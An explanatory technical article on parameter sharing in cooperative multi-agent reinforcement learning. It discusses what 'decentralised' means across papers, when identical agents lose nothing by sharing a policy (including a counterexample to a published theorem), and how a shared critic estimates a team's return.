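# Parameter sharing and the estimation of a team's return in decentralised cooperative reinforcement learning

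## The learning problem and what "decentralised" means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment and try to maximise the team's total reward. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) lists traffic signals, power dispatch and robot control among the applications. An agent often sees only its own surroundings, and sometimes only its own reward. Whether it can still estimate how well the whole team will do depends a good deal on whether the agents are alike and whether they all run the same neural network.

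Suppose, for example, that four identical robots work in a warehouse whose floor is a grid. Each robot sees the cells within two steps of itself and knows the direction of its current destination. At every time step it moves one cell in one of four directions, or waits. A robot that drops off a parcel earns 1 and gets a new destination; at all other steps it earns 0. If two robots try to enter the same cell, both stay where they are. Real benchmarks are similar. *MATES* (Abboud and Gal, 2026), a method for adapting single-robot policies to teams, trains 64 agents on a grid where each heads for an assigned goal, avoids obstacles and other agents, and gets a new goal on arrival.

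A robot picks its actions using a policy, $\pi(a \mid o)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ when the robot observes $o$. Its return is the sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that delivers a parcel two steps from now, and nothing else, has a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Some papers define the team return as the sum of the robots' returns, and others as the average. If a second robot delivers three steps from now and the other two deliver nothing, the sum is $0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539$ and the average over the four robots is about 0.385. Dividing by a fixed number of robots doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the number a network has to predict.

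The value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the expected return when it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much higher the expected return is when the agent takes $a$ first than when it follows $\pi$ from the start.

Q-learning estimates the value of each action under the best possible play and derives the policy from those estimates. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it computes

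$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)$$

and adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$. Here $b$ runs over the actions open to the agent in $s'$, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The quantity $\delta$ is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the old prediction and the reward received plus the next (discounted) prediction. Say a robot valued a move at 0.5, received nothing for it, and arrived in a cell where its best action is worth 0.81. The TD error is $0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.5 = 0.229$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the value of the move rises to about 0.523.

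Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the weights $\theta$ of a policy network directly. Writing $J(\theta)$ for the expected return, they follow the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

which makes actions more probable when they turned out better than usual. REINFORCE, one of the oldest of these methods, waits until the end of an episode and puts the observed return in place of the advantage. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and use its TD error instead. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular actor-critic method, also limits how far the policy can move in one update. With several robots there is a choice about what the critic reads. A local critic predicts from one robot's own observations; a central critic reads the full state or everybody's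 observations, and serves only in training.

None of these formulas yet allows for a robot that can't see the whole floor. The standard model for that is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by the following ingredients:

- a set of $n$ agents, and a set of states (in the warehouse: where all the robots are and where they are going);
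- for each agent, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability of reaching $s'$ when the agents together take the joint action $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ in $s$;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of what the agents then see;
- one reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the team;
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor.

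The robot's latest observation of the nearby cells may leave out something that matters, such as a queue it passed a moment ago. So a local policy in general maps the agent's whole history $h_i$ of actions and observations to its next action. Policies that use only the latest observation are popular but, as Amato points out, can be arbitrarily worse.

The number of possible observation histories grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose a robot has five actions and three steps, and its sensor reports only "clear" or "blocked". It then has $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ possible observation histories, which gives $5^7 = 78{,}125$ deterministic policies for one robot and about 6.1 billion combinations for two. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case effort is essentially doubly exponential. The problem would be far easier if every robot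 saw the whole floor, because one could solve it as a single-agent problem over joint actions and give each robot its part of the solution.

### One reward for all, or one reward each

A Dec-POMDP has a single reward function, and every agent receives its output in full. In the warehouse this common reward would pay each of the four robots 1 whenever any of them delivers. The alternative is to pay only the robot that made the delivery, and to judge the team by the sum of these individual rewards:

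$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\big(r_{1,t} + r_{2,t} + \dots + r_{N,t}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the joint policy, $N$ the number of agents and $r_{i,t}$ the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$. Jiang and colleagues treat the common reward as the special case in which all $N$ rewards are always equal. (The formula then counts the same reward $N$ times over, which is harmless for ranking policies.)

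The two settings are formally similar but give a learner different information. With a common reward, each robot receives at every step the quantity whose discounted sum it has to predict, whereas with individual rewards it receives only one of that quantity's four terms. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) notes that identical rewards greatly simplify the problem, because each agent can then estimate the value function locally, without exchanging information. But the agents in that paper's model all see the full state, and a warehouse robot with a common reward would still have to predict the whole team's deliveries from the few cells around it.

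### Identical agents and one network

The four robots are homogeneous agents. They have the same observations, actions and role, so swapping two of them changes nothing essential. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) calls agents homogeneous if they can be put in any other order without changing the behaviour of the environment. For this, all agents must share one set of possible actions, one set of possible observations and one reward function, and exchanging their actions among them must not change the transition probabilities.

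Taken literally, that test is too strict for robots. Two robots stand in different places, so exchanging only their actions leads to a different state of the floor. If their reward functions were the same function of state and joint action, every robot would receive the same reward at every step. The sensible reading is to exchange the robots' positions, destinations and rewards along with their actions. Amato uses a looser test, which requires only the same action and observation spaces and so would also admit a robot that receives extra reward for heavy parcels.

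Parameter sharing means that all agents use the same network weights, each feeding in its own observation. The idea goes back to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), where two simulated hunters that updated one common policy learned to catch prey faster than two separate learners, but ended up no better at it. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) applied the idea to deep networks by training a single policy on the experience of all agents.

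Parameter sharing is attractive in the warehouse because one network learns from four robots' experience at each time step and only one set of weights has to be stored. The robots can still act differently because they observe different things. Where different observations are not enough, designers append each robot's identity to its observation, which Terry and colleagues call agent indication. Whether the team loses anything by sharing parameters depends on symmetry.

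### Three uses of "fully decentralised"

Papers use "fully decentralised" for at least three different arrangements, and two papers with nearly the same title can make very different assumptions about what information the agents exchange.

Jiang and colleagues use "decentralised" most strictly. In their usage, an agent may not share its actions, experiences or network parameters during or after training, and must treat the other agents as part of the environment. A robot that runs its own learning program and has no radio would qualify if it could register its own reward. With a common reward, however, something has to detect every delivery and report it to all four robots. Strictly decentralised learning under a common reward therefore still involves one central signal, the reward.

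Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, let agents communicate. The agents sit at the nodes of a network whose links can change over time, and each sends its neighbours its current estimate of the value function, so that the estimates converge by repeated averaging. There is no central controller, and the paper calls the setting "fully decentralized" because each agent receives its reward and executes its action locally. But the model assumes that every agent observes the global state and the actions of all the others, so only the rewards are private. In the warehouse, this would be like having a ceiling camera that sends its picture to every robot.

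This usage continues in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026), which describes the 2018 result in the same words. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise define decentralised learning as peer-to-peer exchange without a server. They contrast it with federated learning, in which a server typically averages the agents' parameters and sends the result back. However, Zhang, Yang and Başar, three of the 2018 authors, use "fully decentralized" in their 2019 overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for agents with no explicit exchange, and "networked agents" for those that communicate with neighbours. Amato also wants to call methods with such communication distributed or networked, and "networked agents" is the clearer name.

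The remaining usage depends only on the networks' inputs. Abboud and Gal call their training decentralised because neither the policy nor the critic receives the global state or the joint action, although the agents share parameters. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) also classifies parameter-sharing versions of independent actor-critic and independent PPO as decentralised training. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further, calling agents "independent" even though they share one Q-network and one replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a learner draws its training examples. *MARL-GPT* (2026) uses "fully decentralized" to describe execution alone.

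### Why a shared network is a central component

Amato says of this last usage that parameter sharing "isn't strictly DTE" (decentralised training and execution), because separate agents could not learn that way online. Suppose each of the four robots computes a correction to the weights from its own trip. If each applies only its own correction, there are four different networks after a single step. The robots can keep sharing one network only if, at every update, something collects the four corrections (or the raw experience behind them), combines them and sends the result back.

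The people who introduced sharing seem to have known this. Tan assumes in a footnote that one hunter keeps the policy, and that the other sends that hunter its observations, receives an action in return and then reports the reward. Gupta and colleagues write of their own method that "the control is decentralized but the learning is not". Terry and colleagues call full sharing the most extreme case of centralised learning. That seems too strong, since a central critic uses far more information from the other agents for each prediction than a shared local critic does.

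Amato classifies parameter sharing as centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). In CTDE, training may use information from all agents, typically in a simulator, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. To Amato's knowledge, nobody has formally defined CTDE, and some methods are borderline cases because their agents only agree on a set of random seeds.

The distinction still affects how to interpret results. Jiang and colleagues include independent PPO in their survey of fully decentralised methods and report that it performs comparably to CTDE methods on StarCraft combat tasks, a standard benchmark. According to Amato, the standard implementations behind the impressive results share parameters, which the survey's definition excludes, though versions without sharing can also do well. The distinction also matters for estimating a team's return, because a local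 critic with shared weights takes one robot's observations as input but is trained on the experience of all four, whereas strictly separate learners each train only on their own robot's experience.

The information available during training can differ from what is available afterwards, and Amato separates the agent from the algorithm that trains it. Only the learning algorithm uses rewards. A policy never takes them as an input, so a trained robot can work in a warehouse where there are none.

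| Arrangement | What the learning algorithm has in training | What an agent has when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution | All agents' histories, actions and observations, and the team's reward | All agents' histories, through a controller that picks every action |
| CTDE in general | Any information from all agents, possibly including the true state and their policies | Its own history |
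| Shared weights with local inputs (a form of CTDE) | For each prediction, one agent's own data; for each update of the weights, data or corrections from all agents | Its own history, a copy of the common network and often its own index |
| Networked agents | Its own reward and its neighbours' messages; for Zhang and colleagues, also the full state and all actions | For Zhang and colleagues, the full state; in some methods, messages as well |
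| Strictly decentralised | Its own history and a reward, common or individual | Its own history |

The entry for networked agents is the least settled. Amato describes these methods as communicating during both training and execution, as do Jiang and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithms, however, the messages carry value estimates, which only the learning step uses. A robot could therefore switch off its radio once its policy is finished, but it would still need the picture from the ceiling.

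### Why teammates' learning unsettles a single learner

A robot that learns alone among other learners faces an environment whose rules appear to shift. Jiang and colleagues show this with the transition probabilities as agent $i$ experiences them:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\, \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s).$$

The subscript $-i$ stands for all agents except $i$. The environment dynamics $P$ stay fixed, but agent $i$ experiences them averaged over the other agents' actions, and this average changes whenever the others update their policies $\pi_{-i}$. The literature calls this non-stationarity.

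Suppose robot A stands next to its packing station, and robot B could enter the station's cell from the other side. Early in training, B picks among its five actions at random, so it tries to enter one time in five, and A's move into the cell succeeds with probability 0.8. Later, B learns that the cell lies on its own shortest route and tries to enter nine times in ten, so A's move succeeds with probability 0.1. The value that A learned for this move is now badly wrong, although the floor and the motors haven't changed.

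The proof that Q-learning converges assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it no longer applies when each agent runs Q-learning by itself. A replay buffer adds to the problem because it mixes in experience with teammates whose policies have since changed. Amato recounts that early work on deep independent Q-learning got better results with the buffer switched off. In a later remedy, the agents replay the same moments at the same time, which they can arrange by agreeing on random seeds in advance. Agents can also take turns learning. While one learns, the others keep their policies fixed, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. This leads to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone, but the equilibrium may be a poor one, and someone has to organise the turns.

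Policy-gradient methods are less affected, at least in theory. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin et al., 2000) considers agents that all receive the same payoff and gives a distributed algorithm that finds a local optimum of the joint policy. Amato explains that the agents' separate gradient steps are together equivalent to one gradient step for the whole team, provided that all agents update at the same time and on the same episodes. Uncoordinated changes are therefore a greater danger than simultaneous ones.

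The environment is still non-stationary when all four robots run the same network, because every update changes a robot's teammates as well as the robot itself. But the robots all change in the same way and at the same time, so at any point in training, robot A's network can also be used to work out what robot B would do, given B's position and observations.

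## When identical agents lose nothing by sharing a policy

Sharing a policy excludes every joint policy in which two robots would respond differently to the same observation, so the best team return with sharing cannot exceed the best return without it. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, describe a class of games for which they claim these two returns are always equal. Their model is a Markov game, which has states, joint actions and transition probabilities like a Dec-POMDP but a separate reward function $R^i$ for each agent, and the team's reward is the average of the individual rewards. They use the claimed equality to justify a training method that keeps the agents' policy networks similar by averaging them.

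### The definition, and a flaw in it

Chen and colleagues use permutations to formally define swapping homogeneous agents. A permutation $M$ reorders a list with one entry per agent. With two robots, the only permutation that changes the order is $M(x^1, x^2) = (x^2, x^1)$.

The definition first requires that all agents have the same set of actions and that the state be a list of local states, $s = (s^1, \dots, s^N)$, all taken from one set. In the warehouse, a robot's local state is the cell it stands in and its destination.

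The transition probabilities and the rewards must then respect every permutation:

$$P(Ms' \mid Ms, Ma) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(Ms, Ma) = M R(s, a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the list of individual rewards. If two robots trade cells, destinations and actions, they also trade their rewards and their chances of ending up in any given place. The warehouse qualifies as long as the motors are alike, the collision rule treats all robots equally and everybody's new destinations come from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues also list teams that fail, such as a navigation task where half the agents are small and fast and the other half big and slow.

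The remaining condition is about what the agents see. Each agent has an observation function $o^i$ that turns the state into that agent's own view of it, and the views must move with the agents:

$$\big(o^1(Ms), \dots, o^N(Ms)\big) = M\big(o^1(s), \dots, o^N(s)\big).$$

After a swap, robot 2 sees exactly what robot 1 saw before. Each $o^i$ must also be bijective, so that every robot could work out the entire state from its own observation. With two robots, both conditions hold if each robot's observation lists its own local state first: $o^1(s) = (s^1, s^2)$ and $o^2(s) = (s^2, s^1)$.

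With three or more robots, the two halves of this condition contradict each other. If we swap robots 2 and 3, robot 1's entry in the list of observations doesn't move, so robot 1 must see the same as before. But the state has changed (unless robots 2 and 3 were in identical local states), and a one-to-one function must give different states different observations. Chen and colleagues' three-agent illustration has this problem. Each agent sees its own position and the shapes in front of all three agents, in clockwise order, so it can't tell which teammate stands where.

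The definition is easily repaired by requiring an observation to reveal everything about the state except which teammate is which. Definitions of this kind are still in use. *MASkillBlender* (2026), a method for teams of humanoid robots, also requires that the agents' local states come from one set and that swapping agents swaps their rewards and observations accordingly.

### One policy for two swapped robots

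The theorem of Chen and colleagues is that in a homogeneous game

$$\max_{\pi^1, \dots, \pi^N} J(\pi^1, \dots, \pi^N) \;=\; \max_{\pi_o} J(\pi_o, \dots, \pi_o).$$

On the left, each agent has its own policy, which takes the state as input. On the right, every agent applies the same function $\pi_o$ to its own observation.

Suppose a packing station lies in an aisle, with robot A in the cell to its west and robot B in the cell to its east. Both have a parcel for the station. If both try to enter, neither moves, so one should go while the other waits. Suppose the best plan is for A to go. If the robots swap places, then by symmetry letting B go is exactly as good as letting A go was before the swap. The team can therefore follow the rule "the robot in the west goes first" in both states, and one network can represent that rule. Given a robot's own cell followed by the other robot's cell, the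 network maps (west cell, east cell) to "go" and (east cell, west cell) to "wait".

The plan "A always goes first" is also optimal, but it treats the two states inconsistently, and a shared network could carry it out only if its input identified which robot is A. The theorem only needs one optimal plan that is consistent under swaps. The proof asserts that, for an arbitrary state $s$ and the swap $M$ of agents $i$ and $j$, some optimal joint policy satisfies $\pi^i(\cdot \mid s) = \pi^j(\cdot \mid Ms)$. Since $o^i(s) = o^j(Ms)$, the two agents then respond identically to identical observations, so one function can serve both.

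The example also shows why the agents' points of view matter. If both robots fed the raw list (A's cell, B's cell) into one network, they would get the same action probabilities in every state.

### When two robots see the same thing

The hard case for the theorem is a state in which two agents receive the same observation but the team needs them to act differently. The assumption that observation functions are one-to-one partly rules this out. Suppose $o^i(s) = o^j(s)$, and let $Ms$ be the state $s$ with the two agents swapped. Then $o^j(Ms) = o^i(s) = o^j(s)$, and because $o^j$ is one-to-one, $Ms = s$. The two agents can therefore receive the same observation only if their local states are the same.

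The condition on observations excludes, for example, robots whose sensors detect only what lies ahead. In the aisle, both robots would observe "station ahead, another robot behind it", so a shared network couldn't send one in and hold the other back.

But nothing in the definition excludes identical local states. Add a charging bay that holds several robots, with a door that lets one robot through at a time. Two robots stand in the bay with the same destination, and if both try to leave, neither gets out. Say the team earns 1 if exactly one of them leaves at the next step. This game meets every condition. With separate policies, one robot leaves, the other waits, and the team earns 1 for certain. With a shared policy, each leaves with the same probability $p$, and the team earns

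$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The theorem is therefore false as stated. The error is the assertion that some optimal joint policy satisfies $\pi^i(\cdot \mid s) = \pi^j(\cdot \mid Ms)$. In the bay $Ms = s$, so such a policy would have to give both robots the same action probabilities, which no optimal joint policy does.

Chen and colleagues come close to this case. They discuss a one-step game with a single state, which pays the team only if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, and exclude it on the ground that its observation functions don't move with the agents. With only one state and identical local states, however, there is nothing to move. What the game really violates is the condition on rewards, because it matters who chooses 0. If the team is paid for any even split, all the conditions hold and sharing still costs something. (With two agents, this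 is the game in which they must choose different actions.)

The theorem holds if we add the assumption that no two agents are ever in the same local state. We can then group the joint states into families whose members differ only by a permutation of the agents, choose the best joint action for one state in each family, and copy it to the others by permuting the actions in the same way as the agents. The copying is unambiguous because, when all the local states differ, exactly one permutation leads from one member of a family to another. The warehouse floor satisfies the assumption because a cell holds only one robot. Chen and colleagues get the same effect in an appendix by giving each agent in the one-step game a unique local state, which makes the game homogeneous and amounts to agent indication.

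The theorem also assumes that every robot sees the whole floor, up to the identities of its teammates. If robots see only two cells in each direction, two of them in different aisles may well have the same observation when only one of them should take a detour. Chen and colleagues drop full observability for their practical algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

In the bay, the robots can try again, which limits the loss from sharing a policy. If the team earns 1 when the first robot gets out, and $\gamma = 0.9$, a fair coin toss at every step gives an expected return of $0.5/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.5) \approx 0.91$, compared with 1 for an agreed order. In other settings, the agents soon end up in different situations even if they start out identical. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, give each agent a random rank at every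 step to break ties between identical agents. In a foraging task, where food keeps reappearing at random places, their method did about equally well without the ranks.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study one-step games with a common payoff, in which all players are in the same position. They prove that, except in degenerate games, if the best shared strategy is randomised, the players could do better by making their strategies slightly different. In games with random payoffs, for two to five players with two to five actions each, the best shared strategy they found was randomised in 36 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the game. It was never randomised in games designed to reward everybody for choosing the same action.

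Fine-tuning one robot alone won't find the improvement. As the title of Emmons and colleagues' paper indicates, a local optimum among shared strategies is a Nash equilibrium, so changing one player's strategy alone can't raise the payoff. In the bay, if the other robot leaves with probability one half, the chance that exactly one robot gets out is one half, whatever the first robot does.

### What symmetry does guarantee

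A symmetric game always has a symmetric optimum in a weaker sense. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that some optimal joint policy is permutation invariant: it gives the joint action $a$ in state $s$ the same probability as the reordered action in the reordered state. In the bay, such a policy tosses one coin to choose which robot leaves, so each has an equal chance and exactly one leaves. Robots that choose independently can't reproduce this because they don't share a coin. Li and colleagues then use identical, independent local policies, which their proposition doesn't cover. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, formally define when agents are interchangeable, but state that they don't prove that an optimal symmetric policy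 exists.

Control theorists have studied this question under the name of exchangeable teams and found two ways to close the gap. One is to require convexity, which means that a mixture of two joint policies never has a higher cost than the same mixture of their costs. Sanjari and Yüksel (2019), in *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit*, show that an optimal policy for a convex problem can be identical across agents, because any optimal policy can be averaged over all permutations of the agents without raising the cost. The bay problem isn't convex, since "A leaves, B waits" and "B leaves, A waits" both always succeed, but their average is a pair of independent coin tosses that fails half the time. For non-convex teams, *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time* (2024) shows only that there is an optimum that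 is exchangeable, but not necessarily the same for every agent.

Identical agents also lose little or nothing by sharing a policy when there are very many of them. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing*, consider teams in which an agent's costs and dynamics depend on the others only through the distribution of their states. Identical, independently randomised policies are optimal for such a team if it is infinite and nearly optimal if it is large. The intuition is the law of large numbers. If half of the robots should use the north door and each tosses a coin, the fraction that goes north has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points with four robots and 2.5 with four hundred, so the result offers little assurance for a team of four.

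### Exchangeability in Chu and Ye

In *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Chu and Ye (2017) make an earlier and much simpler attempt to say when sharing is safe. They call agents $i$ and $j$ exchangeable if swapping them at any time step leaves every other agent's observation unchanged, and if both can encounter the same set of observations. They conclude that agents should take the same action whenever they have the same local observation.

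The argument is weak. It starts from an optimal policy $\mu^*$ that every agent follows, so it assumes that a shared optimum exists. It also sets no condition on transitions or rewards, so a fast robot and a slow one would count as identical if they looked alike and had the same sensors. Chu and Ye's policies are also deterministic, so two robots sharing a policy in the bay would either both keep pushing for the door or both keep waiting for ever.

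Chu and Ye also use exchangeability to justify sharing a central critic, which reads all observations and actions. They share it if the agents either receive a common reward or are exchangeable. Sharing is sound under a common reward, because every agent's critic would predict the same sum of rewards. A common reward doesn't make the agents alike, though. In Wang and Lawry's counterexample, the team's common reward equals agent 1's action. Sharing a critic is more doubtful under individual rewards, because in the same state a robot that is about to deliver has a higher return than one that has just set out. Chu and Ye also tested a task that meets neither condition, in which several walking robots carry a package together. Sharing both the policy and the critic did badly, but sharing only the policy did well, as did a method that shared nothing. This is only one task, but it suggests that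 sharing a policy and sharing a critic need separate justifications.

### One value function for every agent

Identical agents can use one value function even when their individual rewards differ, provided that each agent applies it from its own point of view. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016) prove this for swarms in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, where they aim to infer a reward function that explains a swarm's recorded behaviour. In their model, all agents follow the same policy $\pi$, each agent's reward depends on its own observation, and observations and transitions respect permutations as they do for Chen and colleagues. Because they assume a common policy, the result holds whether or not sharing is optimal.

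Let $V^{(n)}(s)$ be the value function for agent $n$'s own rewards, and let $\sigma$ swap the local states of agents 1 and 2. Then

$$V^{(1)}(s) = V^{(2)}(\sigma(s)).$$

Robot 2 would expect in robot 1's place exactly what robot 1 expects there now. The robots don't see $s$, however, so Šošić and colleagues define a local value, which averages over all the states the swarm might be in at time $t$, given what the agent observes:

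$$V^{(n)}_t(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{(n)}(s) \mid o^{(n)} = o\right].$$

They prove that this function is the same for all agents if permuting the agents leaves the distribution of initial states unchanged. The distribution then stays symmetric over time, so the observation $o$ gives the same information about the surroundings whichever robot makes it. The assumption about the initial distribution is necessary because, if robot 1 always began its shift in the busiest corner, "no robot within two cells" would mean something different for robot 1 than for the others. The local value can also change over time, though it converges if the swarm approaches a steady state.

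This helps learning because one agent's value function can be used for any agent. A single local critic can therefore learn from every agent's experience, and Šošić and colleagues can treat the swarm's problem as a single-agent problem.

It is tempting to go further and multiply. If all $N$ robots have the same value function, perhaps the team's return is $N$ times what one robot predicts. That is true on average over whole episodes. With a symmetric start and a shared policy, all agents have the same expected return before anything happens, as follows from a result of Wang and Lawry, and the team's expected sum is $N$ times that number. But it isn't true at a given moment. Wang and Lawry also prove that the value of the summed reward is the sum of the individual values in the same state,

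$$V^{\text{team}}(s) = V^{(1)}(s) + \dots + V^{(N)}(s),$$

and the terms of this sum usually differ, because the robots are in different places.

In an example with two robots and $\gamma = 0.9$, each robot's return counts only its next delivery. Robot A observes that it will deliver in two steps, so its own return is 0.81, but it cannot see robot B. The team's return is 1.62 if B also delivers in two steps and $0.81 + 0.9^{10} \approx 1.16$ if B needs ten. A's observation and its value are the same in both cases. If the cases are equally likely, A's best estimate of the team's return is about 1.39, which is off by 0.23 either way. Doubling A's own value would give 1.62, which is right only if B also delivers in two steps.

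The obstacle is A's limited view, not the shared network. If A saw the whole floor, it could evaluate the common value function once from its own position and once from B's, then add the results to get $V(s^A, s^B) + V(s^B, s^A)$. A robot that sees only two cells in each direction lacks the $s^B$ it needs for this calculation.

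## How a shared network estimates a common team return

Robot A cannot see robot B, so it can at best predict the team return averaged over everything B might be doing. With a common reward, A can learn this average from experience, because the reward it receives already counts every robot's deliveries. One method fits each robot's prediction to the whole team return. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) do this in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* with independent PPO, in which all agents share one policy network and one local critic. Another method fits only the sum of the robots' predictions to the team return, so a single robot's prediction is no longer an estimate of that return.

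### One training round

In independent PPO with shared weights, a central trainer repeats four steps:

1. Each robot feeds its own observation into the policy network and draws an action from the resulting probabilities.
2. The trainer records all observations and actions along with the common reward. After enough steps, it computes the discounted sum of the rewards that followed each step.
3. It adjusts the critic so that the prediction from each robot's observation moves closer to the team return that followed.
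4. It adjusts the policy so that actions become more probable if they turned out better than the critic predicted. Then it discards the data and starts again.

In the warehouse example with deliveries two and three steps ahead, the team return of 1.539 becomes the target for all four robots' observations, including that of a robot waiting in an empty corner. Over $B$ recorded steps and $N$ robots, the critic's loss is

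$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{BN}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(V_\phi(o_{i,t}) - G_t\big)^2 .$$

The target $G_t$ has no index $i$ because all agents receive the same reward. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) uses this loss with an added limit on how far a prediction may move in one update. It also rescales the targets by a running mean and standard deviation, since returns can change drastically during training.

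The policy update needs an advantage for each robot. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compute it from TD errors:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{i,t+l}, \qquad \delta_{i,t} = r_t + \gamma V(o_{i,t+1}) - V(o_{i,t}).$$

The sum includes only the first TD error when $\lambda = 0$, and over a whole episode it simplifies to $G_t - V(o_{i,t})$, the recorded team return minus the prediction, when $\lambda = 1$. The chosen value is $\lambda = 0.95$, and the critic's target is $V(o_{i,t}) + A_{i,t}$, which blends recorded rewards with the critic's own later predictions.

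If an action did better than predicted, PPO rewards raising its probability by up to 20 per cent, so an action with probability 0.2 is rewarded for increases only up to 0.24. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed this limit on the policy and the one on the critic, the method did poorly on all six StarCraft maps they tried, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for it. They suspect that the limit on the policy helps because it keeps teammates from changing abruptly.

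### What the critic converges to

The loss has a simple minimiser if the network is flexible enough to choose its output for each observation separately. Let $d_i(o)$ be the fraction of time steps at which agent $i$ sees observation $o$, and let $v$ be the network's output for $o$. The part of the expected loss that depends on $v$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i(o)\, \mathbb{E}\big[(v - G)^2 \mid \text{agent } i \text{ sees } o\big].$$

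Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives

$$V^*(o) = \frac{\sum_i d_i(o)\, \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{agent } i \text{ sees } o]}{\sum_i d_i(o)}.$$

The network therefore predicts an average of the agents' conditional mean returns, weighted by how often each agent sees $o$.

Say that agent 1 supplies 75 per cent of the cases of some observation, with a mean return of 8, and agent 2 supplies 25 per cent, with a mean of 4. The network predicts $0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 4 = 7$, which is too low by 1 for agent 1 and too high by 3 for agent 2. More training doesn't help, because 7 is the best single number for the mixture. (The means can differ even though the reward is common, because the two agents see $o$ on different occasions. Agent 1 might see an empty neighbourhood mostly at the start of a busy shift, and agent 2 mostly towards the end.)

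The mistake does not arise if the agents are homogeneous, share a policy and start from a symmetric distribution. Their conditional means at any given time step are then equal, by the same symmetry argument that Šošić and colleagues use for local values. Otherwise the designer can avoid the mistake by adding agent indication, which lets the network output 8 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2.

The mistake matters less than one might expect as long as the policy is shared too. Let $Q_i(o,a)$ be the mean team return when agent $i$ sees $o$ and takes action $a$. Since all agents have the same action probabilities at $o$, their combined contribution to the policy gradient there is

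$$\sum_i d_i(o) \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\, Q_i(o,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid o) = d(o) \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\, \bar{Q}(o,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid o),$$

where $d(o)$ is the sum of the $d_i(o)$ and $\bar{Q}$ is the average of the $Q_i$ with the same weights as before. A policy that can't tell the two agents apart can only use the average anyway.

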